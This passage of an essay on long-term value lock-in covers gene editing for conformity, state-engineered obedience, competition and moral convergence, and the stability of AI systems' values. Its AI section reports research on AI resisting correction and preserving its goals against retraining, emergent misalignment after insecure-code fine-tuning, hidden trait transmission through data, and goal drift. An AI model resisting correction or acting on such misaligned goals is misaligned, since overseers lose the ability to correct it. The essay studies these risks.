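Sally's descendants have to keep choosing the same genes, but another participant in the discussion suggested that a suitable package of edits could remove this requirement. This participant thought that embryo selection would not create the danger, but that editing could probably produce an extreme group that sustained itself without coercion. The claim, only a sentence or two long, named four ingredients: substantial heritability, stabilising selection, non-additive genetic variance, and a tendency for similar people to marry each other.

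Under stabilising selection, people in the middle of a trait's range leave more descendants than people at either end. If both very timid and very reckless people tended to have fewer surviving children, natural selection would work against any variant that always made people more timid. A variant that made people more timid in some genetic combinations and less timid in others could survive more easily, because its average effect would be small.

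Effects of this kind produce non-additive variance, or differences that cannot be explained by adding up the separate effects of variants. Sources include dominance, where the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy, and epistasis, where it depends on genes elsewhere in the genome. If personality works like this, some combinations of variants might have large effects but hardly ever occur by chance.

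Suppose, for illustration, that four variants on different chromosomes make people extremely conformist, but only if they have two copies of all four. If each variant accounts for 10% of the copies of its gene in the population, and people mate at random, about one person in 100 million has the full set. Parents choosing among ten embryos would almost never find it. They might not know to look for it, because an ordinary polygenic score adds up separate effects and would largely miss the combination. Someone editing an embryo's genes who knew about the combination could insert all eight copies directly.

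If two people with the full set have children, every child inherits it without further editing. If one of them has a child with an outsider who carries none of the variants, the child gets one copy of each and is no more conformist than anyone else. Even if two people with such mixed parentage had children together, only one child in 256 would have the full set. The trait would therefore stay at full strength inside the group and almost disappear outside it. If the effects were additive, children of mixed marriages would be about halfway between their parents in conformism, and the difference between the group and outsiders would gradually shrink.

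The group still needs its members to marry each other, but it may not have to force them. Similar people tend to have children together, which geneticists call assortative mating. This can happen because people prefer partners like themselves, or because they meet their partners at the same churches, schools and workplaces (social homogamy). Henrich thinks people are much better than any polygenic score at judging the traits they care about in a partner. Extreme conformists might recognise each other easily and find outsiders unsettling. The most durable package of traits would probably include a preference for partners with the same package.

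Editing might matter more than selection, because selection is limited to the parents' genes. Companies already sell embryo screening, but editing is less advanced. In June 2026, Columbia University researchers reported editing early human embryos with much less chromosome damage than in earlier experiments. Dieter Egli, who led the work, says the technique is not ready for reproductive use.

It is unclear whether any combinations would have such a large effect on personality. Finding them could be extremely difficult because there are so many possible combinations. One commenter in a related discussion guessed that detecting them reliably might take genetic data from hundreds of millions or even billions of people, but suggested that people editing genes might not need such reliable evidence, since they could make many promising changes and hope that enough worked.

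Even if the edits worked, they would preserve a trait rather than a set of beliefs. Edits to something more specific, such as how strongly people felt disgust at outsiders, would come closer to fixing the group's values, but people would still have to learn who counted as an outsider. And a small group that kept its values forever would not be a case of global value lock-in while powerful people elsewhere were free to adopt other values.

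### If the state chose

A government could get around several of these difficulties by applying the same edits to everybody. Sally could not marry an unedited outsider if there were none in the country, and the law would require her to edit her children whether or not she wanted to.

*Thoughts on minimizing designer baby drama*, an online discussion from 2015, shows how designing people's values might begin with good intentions. The original poster worried about conflict between enhanced and unenhanced people and suggested, among other ideas, requiring designer babies to have genes for compassion, benevolence and reflectiveness. One reader predicted that the first compulsory genes would instead be for loyalty and obedience to authority. Another thought officials would describe them as "just basic fixes to prevent antisocial personality disorder", and that people marketing each new change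 would first try to get the existing condition classed as an illness, which would also put pressure on health insurers to pay.

These predictions assume that letting the state choose one characteristic would lead to letting it choose more and more. One participant who disagreed thought a law against psychopathy might be acceptable, but that the public would never tolerate compulsory obedience. Another considered mandatory enhancement unlikely because governments did not even make vaccines mandatory. Some governments do require certain vaccines, but making a child permanently obedient would presumably meet more resistance. These objections are weaker in a dictatorship, where the rulers may not need public consent.

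A dictatorship would also control the schools, so it could combine genes and teaching on a much larger scale than any family. The participant who invented Sally feared that a dictatorship's citizens would become more loyal and more fanatical, and that other countries might be unable to reintegrate them even after overthrowing the regime. The traits might then outlast the government that chose them, although people conditioned to obey one leader might obey the next one just as readily.

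A government that wants to preserve its doctrine, and not only its power, faces a serious difficulty in engineering obedient citizens, because they need someone to obey. If the rulers edit their own children to be obedient too, it is unclear whose orders those children will follow when they inherit power. If the rulers exempt their children, the values of those in power can change as easily as before.

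The rulers could try to solve this by living indefinitely and making themselves prefer the founding doctrine and want to keep that preference. Their citizens would keep them in power, which would let them prevent the doctrine from changing. This seems to be the strongest form of the human-design view, but it requires precise control over the minds of living adults, far more than choosing or editing embryos could provide.

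## The case that values will keep changing

Sceptics argue that nobody can fix a society's values for long. Even if its rulers were immortal and could never want to abandon their founding doctrine, neighbouring societies might outgrow them, or they might lose touch with colonies around other stars. They might also think about ethics for a thousand years and reach the same conclusions as everybody else. Some sceptics expect values to converge wherever they start, rather than change endlessly, but that would also prevent a government from preserving its founding doctrine for a million years.

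### Competition

In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson observes that plans have often affected the details of history, but competition and selection among species, cultures, nations, firms and political factions better explain its overall trends. People who hope for a good future tend to imagine that somebody designed it. H. G. Wells, for example, used selection to predict the dystopia in *The Time Machine*, but had conscious planning produce the utopia in *Things to Come*.

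Values can spread through selection without anyone changing their mind. If one culture has more children than another, its values may become more common. If companies kept copying whichever AI systems earned the most money, those systems' goals would become common too, whether or not anyone had chosen them. New technology can also change which values have an advantage. Finnveden and colleagues mention the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread.

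Even a tiny advantage in growth matters over long periods. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows its wealth by 2% a year, while the other spends a little on shrines and grows its wealth by 1.9%. After 1,000 years, the shrine builders own about 27% of the combined wealth. After 10,000 years, they own about one part in 18,000.

Even beings that lived forever would not be protected from competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that bacteria compete fiercely, although people until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal.

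Finnveden and colleagues reply that selection among values requires competing groups. If one coalition is already dominant and can build as many loyal AI systems as it likes, they find it implausible that a new technology would favour a powerless faction's values enough for that faction to overtake it. They also expect values to constrain aligned AI's behaviour much less than people's. A human who loves shrines will probably build some now, but an AI system that wants as many shrines as possible in the long run could reinvest everything first and build them later, so it would grow at 2% like its rival.

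This works only for goals that can wait. People who value leisure today, or refuse to fight, can't postpone their values until they have won. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) describes how competition might favour patience. People who care about the distant future as much as the present are likely to save more, and perhaps to have more children, so their share of the world could keep growing. But patient people can want very different things, such as the welfare of strangers, thousands of years of bliss for themselves, or galaxies to own as collector's items. Competition could therefore make nearly everyone patient without determining what they value.

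How long growth continues also matters. Over a million years, a disadvantage of 0.001 percentage points would leave the shrine builders with the same one part in 18,000. But an economy growing by 2% a year would multiply by about 10^86 in just 10,000 years, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Once growth stopped, a group could increase its share only at other groups' expense. Selection would then depend largely on how easily groups could defend what they had.

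Removing rivals might not stop values from changing. Hanson argues in *Staying Like Foragers* that weak selection between cultures has let people drift back towards the habits and attitudes of foragers, which our DNA makes more natural to us than those of farmers. He thinks wealth, health and peace have made people more willing to indulge these attitudes. He has also suggested that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. Drift towards forager attitudes is a serious problem for a government of ordinary humans, because its officials would have the same inherited tendencies even if it won every war. It is less of a problem for a government run by AI systems, which have no forager ancestors, though their values could drift for other reasons.

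Hanson accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but he expects this to happen much faster if people let central powers regulate competition. MacAskill, for example, has suggested that international rules could stop any country from becoming too populous, to preserve a variety of values while people reflect. Hanson worries that an authority strong enough to enforce such rules could impose its own values. He adds that any power ruling Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That would be too late to prevent a government from lasting a million years.

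### Convergence through reflection

Suppose there are moral facts and careful reasoning tends to discover them. Civilisations with very different traditions might then reach the same values, much as mathematicians in different countries can prove the same theorem. The million-year government could delay this by teaching its doctrine, but its successors would eventually notice the doctrine's mistakes. Under the probability definition, early events could not lock in the final values, because those values would have been predictable from the start.

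A surprising number of people who read drafts of MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay held a strong version of this view. They thought that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was truly valuable and would then try to bring it about.

Advanced AI makes the view more plausible. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a superintelligent adviser could help settle what the consequences would be. It could also point out errors in their reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, which suggests that ethics may seem intractable only because human brains are bad at it.

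MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all this would be enough. They think people agree about health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. Given almost unlimited resources, the first might try to create a state of uniform bliss in which people had few wishes left. The second might consider that state nearly worthless.

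Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but they could end up very far apart if they walk 100 miles.

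Past moral progress may be only weak evidence that values will keep changing. According to the World Values Survey, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, societies tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression as they grow richer and move beyond industry. But this trend towards liberal values might have been an accident. If the Industrial Revolution had happened in China, or Germany had won the Second World War, the world might have moved in another direction. Liberal values might also have spread because they suited economies that needed educated workers, in which case the trend could stop when AI does the work. And much of the progress happened because mistreated groups protested, which is impossible for chickens and would be impossible for digital minds designed never to complain.

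Even if moral facts exist, people might not act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead you to spend the money on strangers, but you would probably still buy the present. Some philosophers think that believing something is wrong necessarily motivates a person to avoid it. If that is true, people could protect their present goals by refusing to find out what is wrong, and if it is false, they could find out and ignore it. The million-year government might use superintelligent advisers only to apply its doctrine, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook.

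Without moral facts, convergence looks even harder. Two people who both believed in maximising pleasure would still have to agree on what pleasure is, what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had. They would also have to reflect in similar ways. One might trust her intuitions while the other preferred simple theories, and neither could appeal to a fact about who was right.

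However, MacAskill and Moorhouse count values as converging only if societies agree almost completely, because they think that getting even one important thing wrong could lose most of the future's value. If a complete set of values consisted of answers to 20 independent questions, and two societies had a 90% chance of agreeing on each after long reflection, they would agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time, but on average they would agree on 18. Someone who only wants to know how much early events matter might give more weight to that average.

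MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask whether people would converge on the *correct* values and be motivated to pursue them. But converging on mistaken values would also make a society's starting values irrelevant. Their case is therefore strong against near-perfect convergence on the truth, but much weaker against rough convergence on some set of values, correct or not. Neither kind of convergence would necessarily change the values of a government that banned philosophy early enough.

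### Whether effects wash out

Another objection is that the future is too unpredictable. On this view, whatever the founders do will "wash out" over long periods, because too many later events will affect the result. In an extreme version, which Finnveden and colleagues consider unlikely, no one will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next 1,000 years.

In 2018 Hanson argued that the historical drift in values looks like a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far it can go. In a simple random walk, where each step goes in a random direction, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each human generation moved values by one unit, they would typically be about 200 units away after 40,000 generations, or a million years. A random walk in one or two dimensions always returns to its starting point eventually,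 but in three or more it may never return, and values can presumably vary in far more than three ways.

This would defeat a plan to keep a doctrine unchanged, but it would not erase the founders' influence. Suppose they push values one unit towards kindness, and every later step is the same as it would have been without the push. Values will then be one unit kinder at every later time, although the difference will be hard to notice among 200 units of random movement. Unpredictability alone would not remove the difference. Something would have to pull values back towards a common point, as competition or convergence could. If each generation halved the difference, less than 0.1% of it would remain after ten generations.

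MacAskill answers the objection by comparing history to a roulette wheel, and to a ball that may roll up and down many hills but eventually comes to rest in a valley. His book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, describes the underlying idea of "early plasticity, later rigidity" as contentious, along with his claims that society is relatively plastic now and that people can shape its future values.

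The roulette analogy refutes the argument that values must keep changing because they always have, but it doesn't prove that history resembles a roulette wheel. The ball settles because friction slows it down and nobody pushes it again. Earth's atmosphere has kept moving for billions of years because the Sun keeps heating it. Which comparison is better depends on whether the things that disturb values will run out.

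MacAskill thinks values could stop changing. People might no longer die or leave inheritance to chance, and they may eventually discover nearly every possible technology, after which no invention could upset society. Even before then, discoveries should become rarer as fewer remain, and better prediction should help leaders avoid many mistakes. A single dominant power, or a lasting balance between several, could stop outsiders from interfering. These are reasons to expect change to slow, but each is a forecast about a world nobody has seen, and comparing them to friction doesn't make them more likely.

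Another problem is that nobody watching a fair roulette wheel can tell where the ball will stop. The analogy therefore supports the claim that values will settle, but not the claim that anyone today can influence where. The landscape fits the second claim better, because a small push makes a lasting difference to a ball on a ridge between two valleys but hardly any to a ball near the bottom of one. MacAskill has to show that we are near a ridge and that we can tell which way to push.

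### A small chance every year

Finnveden and colleagues' argument assumes a fixed yearly chance, *p*, that a society enters a stable state, and it does not depend on any analogy. The probability that the society has entered such a state within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches 100% as *n* grows for any *p* above zero, however small.

The way the chance changes over time matters a great deal. Every row of the table starts at 0.1% a year, and the rows differ only in what happens to the chance afterwards.

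| What happens to the yearly chance | Entered within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 0.1% | 63% | over 99.99% | practically certain |
| It falls more and more slowly, to 0.05% after 1,000 years and 0.01% after 9,000 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| It halves every century | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The argument can work even if the chance falls over time. In the middle row, it falls towards zero and a society is still almost certain to enter a stable state. But if the chance falls fast enough, as in the bottom row, most societies never enter one.

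The argument also assumes that stable states are hard to leave. Suppose a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering one and a 0.01% chance each year of leaving it. In the long run it will spend about 91% of its time in stable states, but each will last only about 10,000 years on average, and the next may have completely different values. For a state to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of ending must be about one in ten million. Someone who thinks such states are impossible would set *p* to zero, and the formula would then give zero however many years pass.

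Finnveden and colleagues reply that a lasting ability to avoid stable states is itself a kind of stability. This seems right, but the stability may be very limited. A society that reliably prevented anyone from fixing its values could still change its views on everything else, so it would not be a case of global value lock-in.

### Settlements light years apart

Distance could also make values hard to fix. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a settlement on one side would wait 200,000 years for a reply from the other. A government with such long delays might struggle to keep its colonies loyal. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 1998 paper in which Hanson describes space settlers who vary greatly and compete to spread, so that selection shapes what they become.

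They reply that a government could avoid most of this by staying small. If it only wanted to survive the end of the Earth, it could settle a few nearby star systems, which messages could reach in a few years. It might also forbid unauthorised space travel, because anyone who escaped could build a rival civilisation.

A government that did spread across the galaxy would have to rely on giving every settlement the same stable values at the start. Suppose it founds a million settlements, and each has a one in a million chance per thousand years of abandoning the doctrine. There is a 63% chance that at least one will abandon it in the first thousand years. After a million years, about 1,000 will have abandoned it, and 99.9% will still follow it. The danger to the doctrine is that the few settlements that abandon it might conquer or outgrow the rest.

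Whether rebel settlements could spread through conquest depends on how easy it is to defend a star system. MacAskill thinks defenders might have a strong and lasting advantage. If so, no settlement could conquer another, and the rebels would stay independent. The original division of space might then last indefinitely, except where owners gave away or traded territory.

The rules for that division would matter enormously. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would hold nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest. Even a carefully chosen procedure could be a mistake, and it might be impossible to correct later. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after AI starts to improve very rapidly. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft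 to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

Dispersal can therefore cause one kind of lock-in while preventing another. Finnveden and colleagues count it as a lock-in event if many independent groups set out in different directions and worldwide coordination becomes permanently impossible. Whether humanity will ever act as one is uncertain until the ships leave, after which it almost certainly won't.

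But dividing territory permanently would not necessarily fix values. Suppose two groups settle the galaxy and give their AI systems goals that never drift. The powerful would then hold only two sets of values, which would be global value lock-in if many others had been possible before. If a thousand very different groups did the same, each would keep its own values, but the overall range might be almost as wide as when they left. If the settlers' values could still drift, their descendants might keep the original borders for millions of years while coming to disagree with everything their founders believed.

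Distance also makes the sceptics' arguments harder to combine. Competition keeps changing values only while groups can gain at each other's expense. If settlements are too far apart to control and easy to defend, much of that competition may end once settlers have claimed every star. Competition would be fiercest during the race to claim them, when a group that stopped to reflect on its values might lose its share of the galaxy to one that didn't.

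## Can an AI system's values be kept stable?

A government that relies on AI to preserve its doctrine has to do three things, and people often mistake success at one for success at all three. Suppose it has built an AI judge to interpret the ban on owning land. It has to store the judge exactly, which error correction makes fairly easy. It also has to give the judge the values the founders intended, because exact storage would preserve any misunderstanding of the ban. Finally, it has to keep those values from changing as the judge learns from its work.

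### Reasons for an AI to protect its goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to keep it. Suppose somebody offers the judge an update that would make it indifferent to landowners. The judge can predict that it would then stop enforcing the ban and that more people would own land. That is a bad result by its present values, so it refuses the update, even if it has no fear of change or loyalty to its old self. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this tendency "goal-content integrity" and listed some exceptions. For example, an AI might change its goals if that made others more willing to cooperate with it.

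The argument shows that the judge has a motive to protect its goals, but not that it would succeed. The judge can refuse an update, but it might not notice its idea of a fair exception shifting slightly with each case. If training left it with a slightly wrong idea of the ban, it would also have just as much reason to protect that idea, and might resist the founders' attempts to correct it.

Forethought's paper on AGI and lock-in gives another reason to expect stability. Hunger, age and social pressure probably change people's values because such changes helped our ancestors reproduce. Evolution gave people rough goals instead of a direct desire for as many descendants as possible, and the goals that worked best for a starving teenager were different from those that worked best for a well-fed grandparent. If developers could make an AI aim directly at what they were training it to do, there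 would be no obvious reason for training to make its goals shift in this way. But today's language models learn first from vast amounts of human writing, so they may pick up some of people's tendency to change their values.

### Learning that changes what a goal means

A commenter on the Forethought paper argued that if an AI kept its goals in a separate file, lock-in would be the default unless those goals included some openness to correction. With goals stored this way, the government would not need its elaborate system of resets, votes and supervisors. One of the paper's authors agreed that separate goals would make most of the discussion of drift irrelevant, but had mostly been imagining AI that didn't store its goals separately.

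The commenter seems right that the file itself would not drift. But its contents would have to refer to things in the world, and the AI's model of the world would keep changing. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes how an AI can replace its ontology, meaning its model of what exists, and find that its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an AI that models the world using classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal has not changed, but it may no longer be able to determine what would satisfy it.

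De Blanc also gives an example simple enough to calculate. An AI believes that it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc wrote a program to match the new positions to the old ones by comparing what the AI would see in each and where each move would take it. This was the program's best result:

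| Position in the new model | Matching position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal of de Blanc's AI is to stand at the right end, so the discovery doesn't disrupt it. But suppose its designers had told it to stand in position 3. According to the table, the new position 4 would satisfy that goal completely and the new position 3 only about half as well, so the AI would move to position 4. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" were the same place, so the designers never had to say which they meant. The program could also reach different answers from different starting values, and de Blanc warns that the method is impractical for large models of the world.

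The ban on owning land has the same weakness. On Earth, land is both soil and something people can charge rent for. A judge that cared about soil and a judge that cared about rent might give identical verdicts for 600,000 years, then disagree about whether the ban covers the floor of a space station. The founders' tests on Earth might not have revealed the difference.

If the judge's values are spread across all its habits of thought, even ordinary learning could change them. Suppose it makes exceptions for families who would otherwise be homeless, and learns, correctly, that more and more of the people claiming floors belong to such families. It gets quicker at recognising them, and later starts to presume that every claimant qualifies. After a century it hardly ever enforces the ban. Error correction would not detect this change, because the hardware made no mistakes.

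### Whether current models have consistent values

Training shapes the behaviour of today's language models by adjusting billions of numbers. The models have no separate file of goals, so researchers have to infer what the models value, if they value anything.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. For each model, they then tried to score the outcomes so that the scores predicted its choices. The scores predicted choices better for larger models. The largest models also had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in only under 1% of the sets of three outcomes sampled.

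Consistent values are not necessarily the ones developers intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference OpenAI presumably did not want it to have.

Mazeika and colleagues also added outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would later reverse. Larger models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, as we would expect from Omohundro's argument. But a model that expresses an aversion to a change may do nothing to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that current models resist. In other experiments, some models have acted to preserve values from earlier training while researchers were training them to behave differently.

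Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences of this kind motivate models to do anything. They worked out how seven models ranked various outcomes, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead told the models how important it was to do well, the resulting entries won 76.8% of the time.

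This is good evidence that the rankings are not goals that drive behaviour in general. It is weaker evidence that the models have no values, since a conscientious translator would also do equally good work for a charity she loved and one she found dull. One result suggests that some values do affect effort. When the sponsor would fund something harmful that developers had probably trained models to reject, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for a competition with no sponsor. The values that developers train deliberately may therefore influence behaviour more than those that researchers find by asking models to choose.

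### Training that changes more than it should

To give a model the right values, developers have to change some of its behavior without altering the rest. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a case where this failed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. It learned to write insecure code, but it also started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

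The same training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code, perhaps for teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the intentions the examples imply as well as from their content. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance can also make a model broadly misaligned, and that subtly wrong advice does slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. If the government trained its judge on a few thousand dishonest verdicts about land, the judge might become dishonest about everything.

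It is unclear how general the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two. The affected models usually learned to write insecure code before they became malicious, so stopping the training early avoided the problem while keeping an average of 93% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work. But both consistently affected models were very large, and models that behaved better at the start tended to worsen more. Both findings are discouraging for efforts to align more capable systems.

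Repairs can also be less complete than they look. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common remedies, a model can behave well on ordinary questions but badly on questions that resemble its harmful training data, such as those that appear inside code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering its internal activity towards honesty as it wrote lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%. Such percentages can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Researchers also still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

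A fault can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A government that trained a new AI judge on the old one's output might therefore pass on faults that its inspectors could not see.

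Some trained values persist through further training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models through the usual two stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In the first stage, a model imitates example answers. In the second, it learns which of two answers people prefer. The researchers regularly asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

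Most of the change came early in the first stage and depended on the training examples. One set of real conversations made a Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration, and this shift was nearly complete after 9% of the training. A different set of examples hardly affected the model's neutrality but made it 15 points more supportive. The second stage usually changed little.

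Bhatia and colleagues traced this apparent stability to the training data. In the standard data for the second stage, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, so the training did little to change the models' values. When the researchers constructed pairs of answers that differed clearly in values, the second stage could change the models' values too.

### Drift during conversations and long tasks

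A model's behaviour can also change during use, even though its weights stay the same. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how far three open models strayed from their usual character as a helpful assistant. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its internal activity. They compared these recordings with the model's normal activity to get a single scale of how much it was acting like an assistant. They then tracked each model's position on this scale through conversations of up to 15 turns.

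The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved much further from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range on the scale reduced harmful answers to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60%, without making the models less capable.

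This drift may be closer to a temporary shift in behavior than to a lasting change of values. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the scale well, but was much less useful for predicting how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A practical question might therefore bring the model back to its usual character. The government could then fix the problem more easily, by restarting the judge, but would find it harder to rule out by testing, because one unusual witness could change how the judge behaved that afternoon.

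Other researchers have given models a goal and then tried to distract them from it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), every model drifted somewhat from its goal over very long tasks, partly because the models increasingly copied patterns from their own earlier actions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated one of these tests with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Each model managed an imaginary investment fund and was told to maximise profit, while messages from other people urged it to reduce emissions instead. All the models kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

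The newer models did worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted. The researchers let an older model, GPT-4o-mini, run the fund until it drifted, then gave its records to a newer model with the original instructions still in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the different versions of this handover. The result supports the idea of giving important decisions to a freshly restarted AI, but only if nobody gives it the full record of a predecessor that drifted.

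A model can also fail by keeping to a goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then told them to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Someone who saw only this behaviour might conclude that the models had very stable values, but they may just have been continuing a pattern.

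The good results also cover a very short time. Each model did the basic test ten times, for a total of 300 steps. Even if every step were independent and none showed drift, the true chance of drift could still be about 1% per step. At that rate, a model would have a 63% chance of drifting within 100 steps. An AI judge that decided one case a day for a million years would decide about 365 million cases.

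AI systems that run for a long time usually keep notes or other memories between sessions, and these can change even if the weights don't. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that such changes can gradually make the systems less reliable. The paper measures reliability, not values, but an AI judge that misremembered its own precedents could change the law even if its values stayed the same.

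An experiment on AI systems that improve their own software is closer to the situation the government would face. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 work on six programming problems in 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, starting each session with the code from the last. Before every session, they restored a short written statement of values to its original wording, which was a crude version of the separate file of goals. One statement favoured openness to change and included an instruction to prefer bold changes to safe ones. Another favoured conservation, which in Schwartz's theory covers security, conformity and tradition.

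The statements affected both the programs and their quality. Across all six problems, models with the openness statement did better than models with no values, and models with the conservation statement did worse. In a variation, Liang and colleagues let the model rewrite its own values, after which results got worse for the values that had performed best and better for those that had performed worst. The reported comparison is of scores, and models with quite different values can get similar scores, so this doesn't show that the values themselves were converging.

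### What developers write down and keep

Developers already write documents that resemble the government's doctrine. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and then learns from the revised answers. The company published a list of principles for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer constitution that explains its reasoning. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. (Who should write such documents is a separate question.)

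A constitution describes the values developers want a model to have, which may differ from the values it ends up with. Developers have to train the model to behave as the text describes, and the experiments with insecure code show how much else training can change. Revising the text doesn't change a model that has already been trained, unless the model reads the new version while it works. Two companies could use the same constitution and end up with models that disagree about cases it doesn't cover.

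The revisions also suggest that developers do not currently want to fix their models' values permanently. Developers correct mistakes, respond to new uses and replace whole models every few months. Their record is a poor test of what a determined government could achieve, because nobody has yet tried to keep one system's values unchanged through decades of learning.

Developers preserve some old models exactly. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company existed. A future user could reload an old model and question it, much as the government would question its original judge. But storing an old model does not ensure that the company's newest model has the same values.

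An old model would be most useful if its replacement proved unreliable. Suppose a new model fails its developer's internal tests because it sometimes does things it has no permission to do. This wouldn't directly show that its values had drifted, since a model can also overstep its limits because it misunderstands its instructions or has learned to finish tasks by any means. A company with competitors would lose money every month it spent finding the cause, while a government with no rivals could keep its old model as judge until the new one passed.

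## How much do genes shape what people value?

Parents might have a child's genes modified to make her conformist, hoping she would keep their values. Whether this worked would depend on how strongly genes influence personality and how strongly personality influences what people consider right. Twin studies suggest that genes substantially influence both personality and political attitudes. But even a highly heritable value can be easy to change.

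### What a heritability figure means

Suppose a government measures loyalty to its doctrine on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score is 60, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) is 10, and heritability is 80%. Then the government falls, new schoolbooks ridicule the doctrine, and everyone's loyalty drops by 20 points. Heritability is still 80%, because people differ from each other as much as before and for the same reasons. But the average is now 40, and a score of 60, which used to be average, would now be higher than the scores of about 98% of the population.

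Heritability can also rise without any increase in the effect of genes. In the example, the variance is 100 (the standard deviation squared), with 80 coming from genetic differences and 20 from differences in experience. If the old government had sent every child to the same kind of boarding school and cut the 20 to 5, heritability would have risen to 80/85, or 94%. A regime that indoctrinated everybody in the same way could therefore make loyalty look almost entirely genetic, even if hardly anyone would have been loyal without the indoctrination.

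### Evidence from twins

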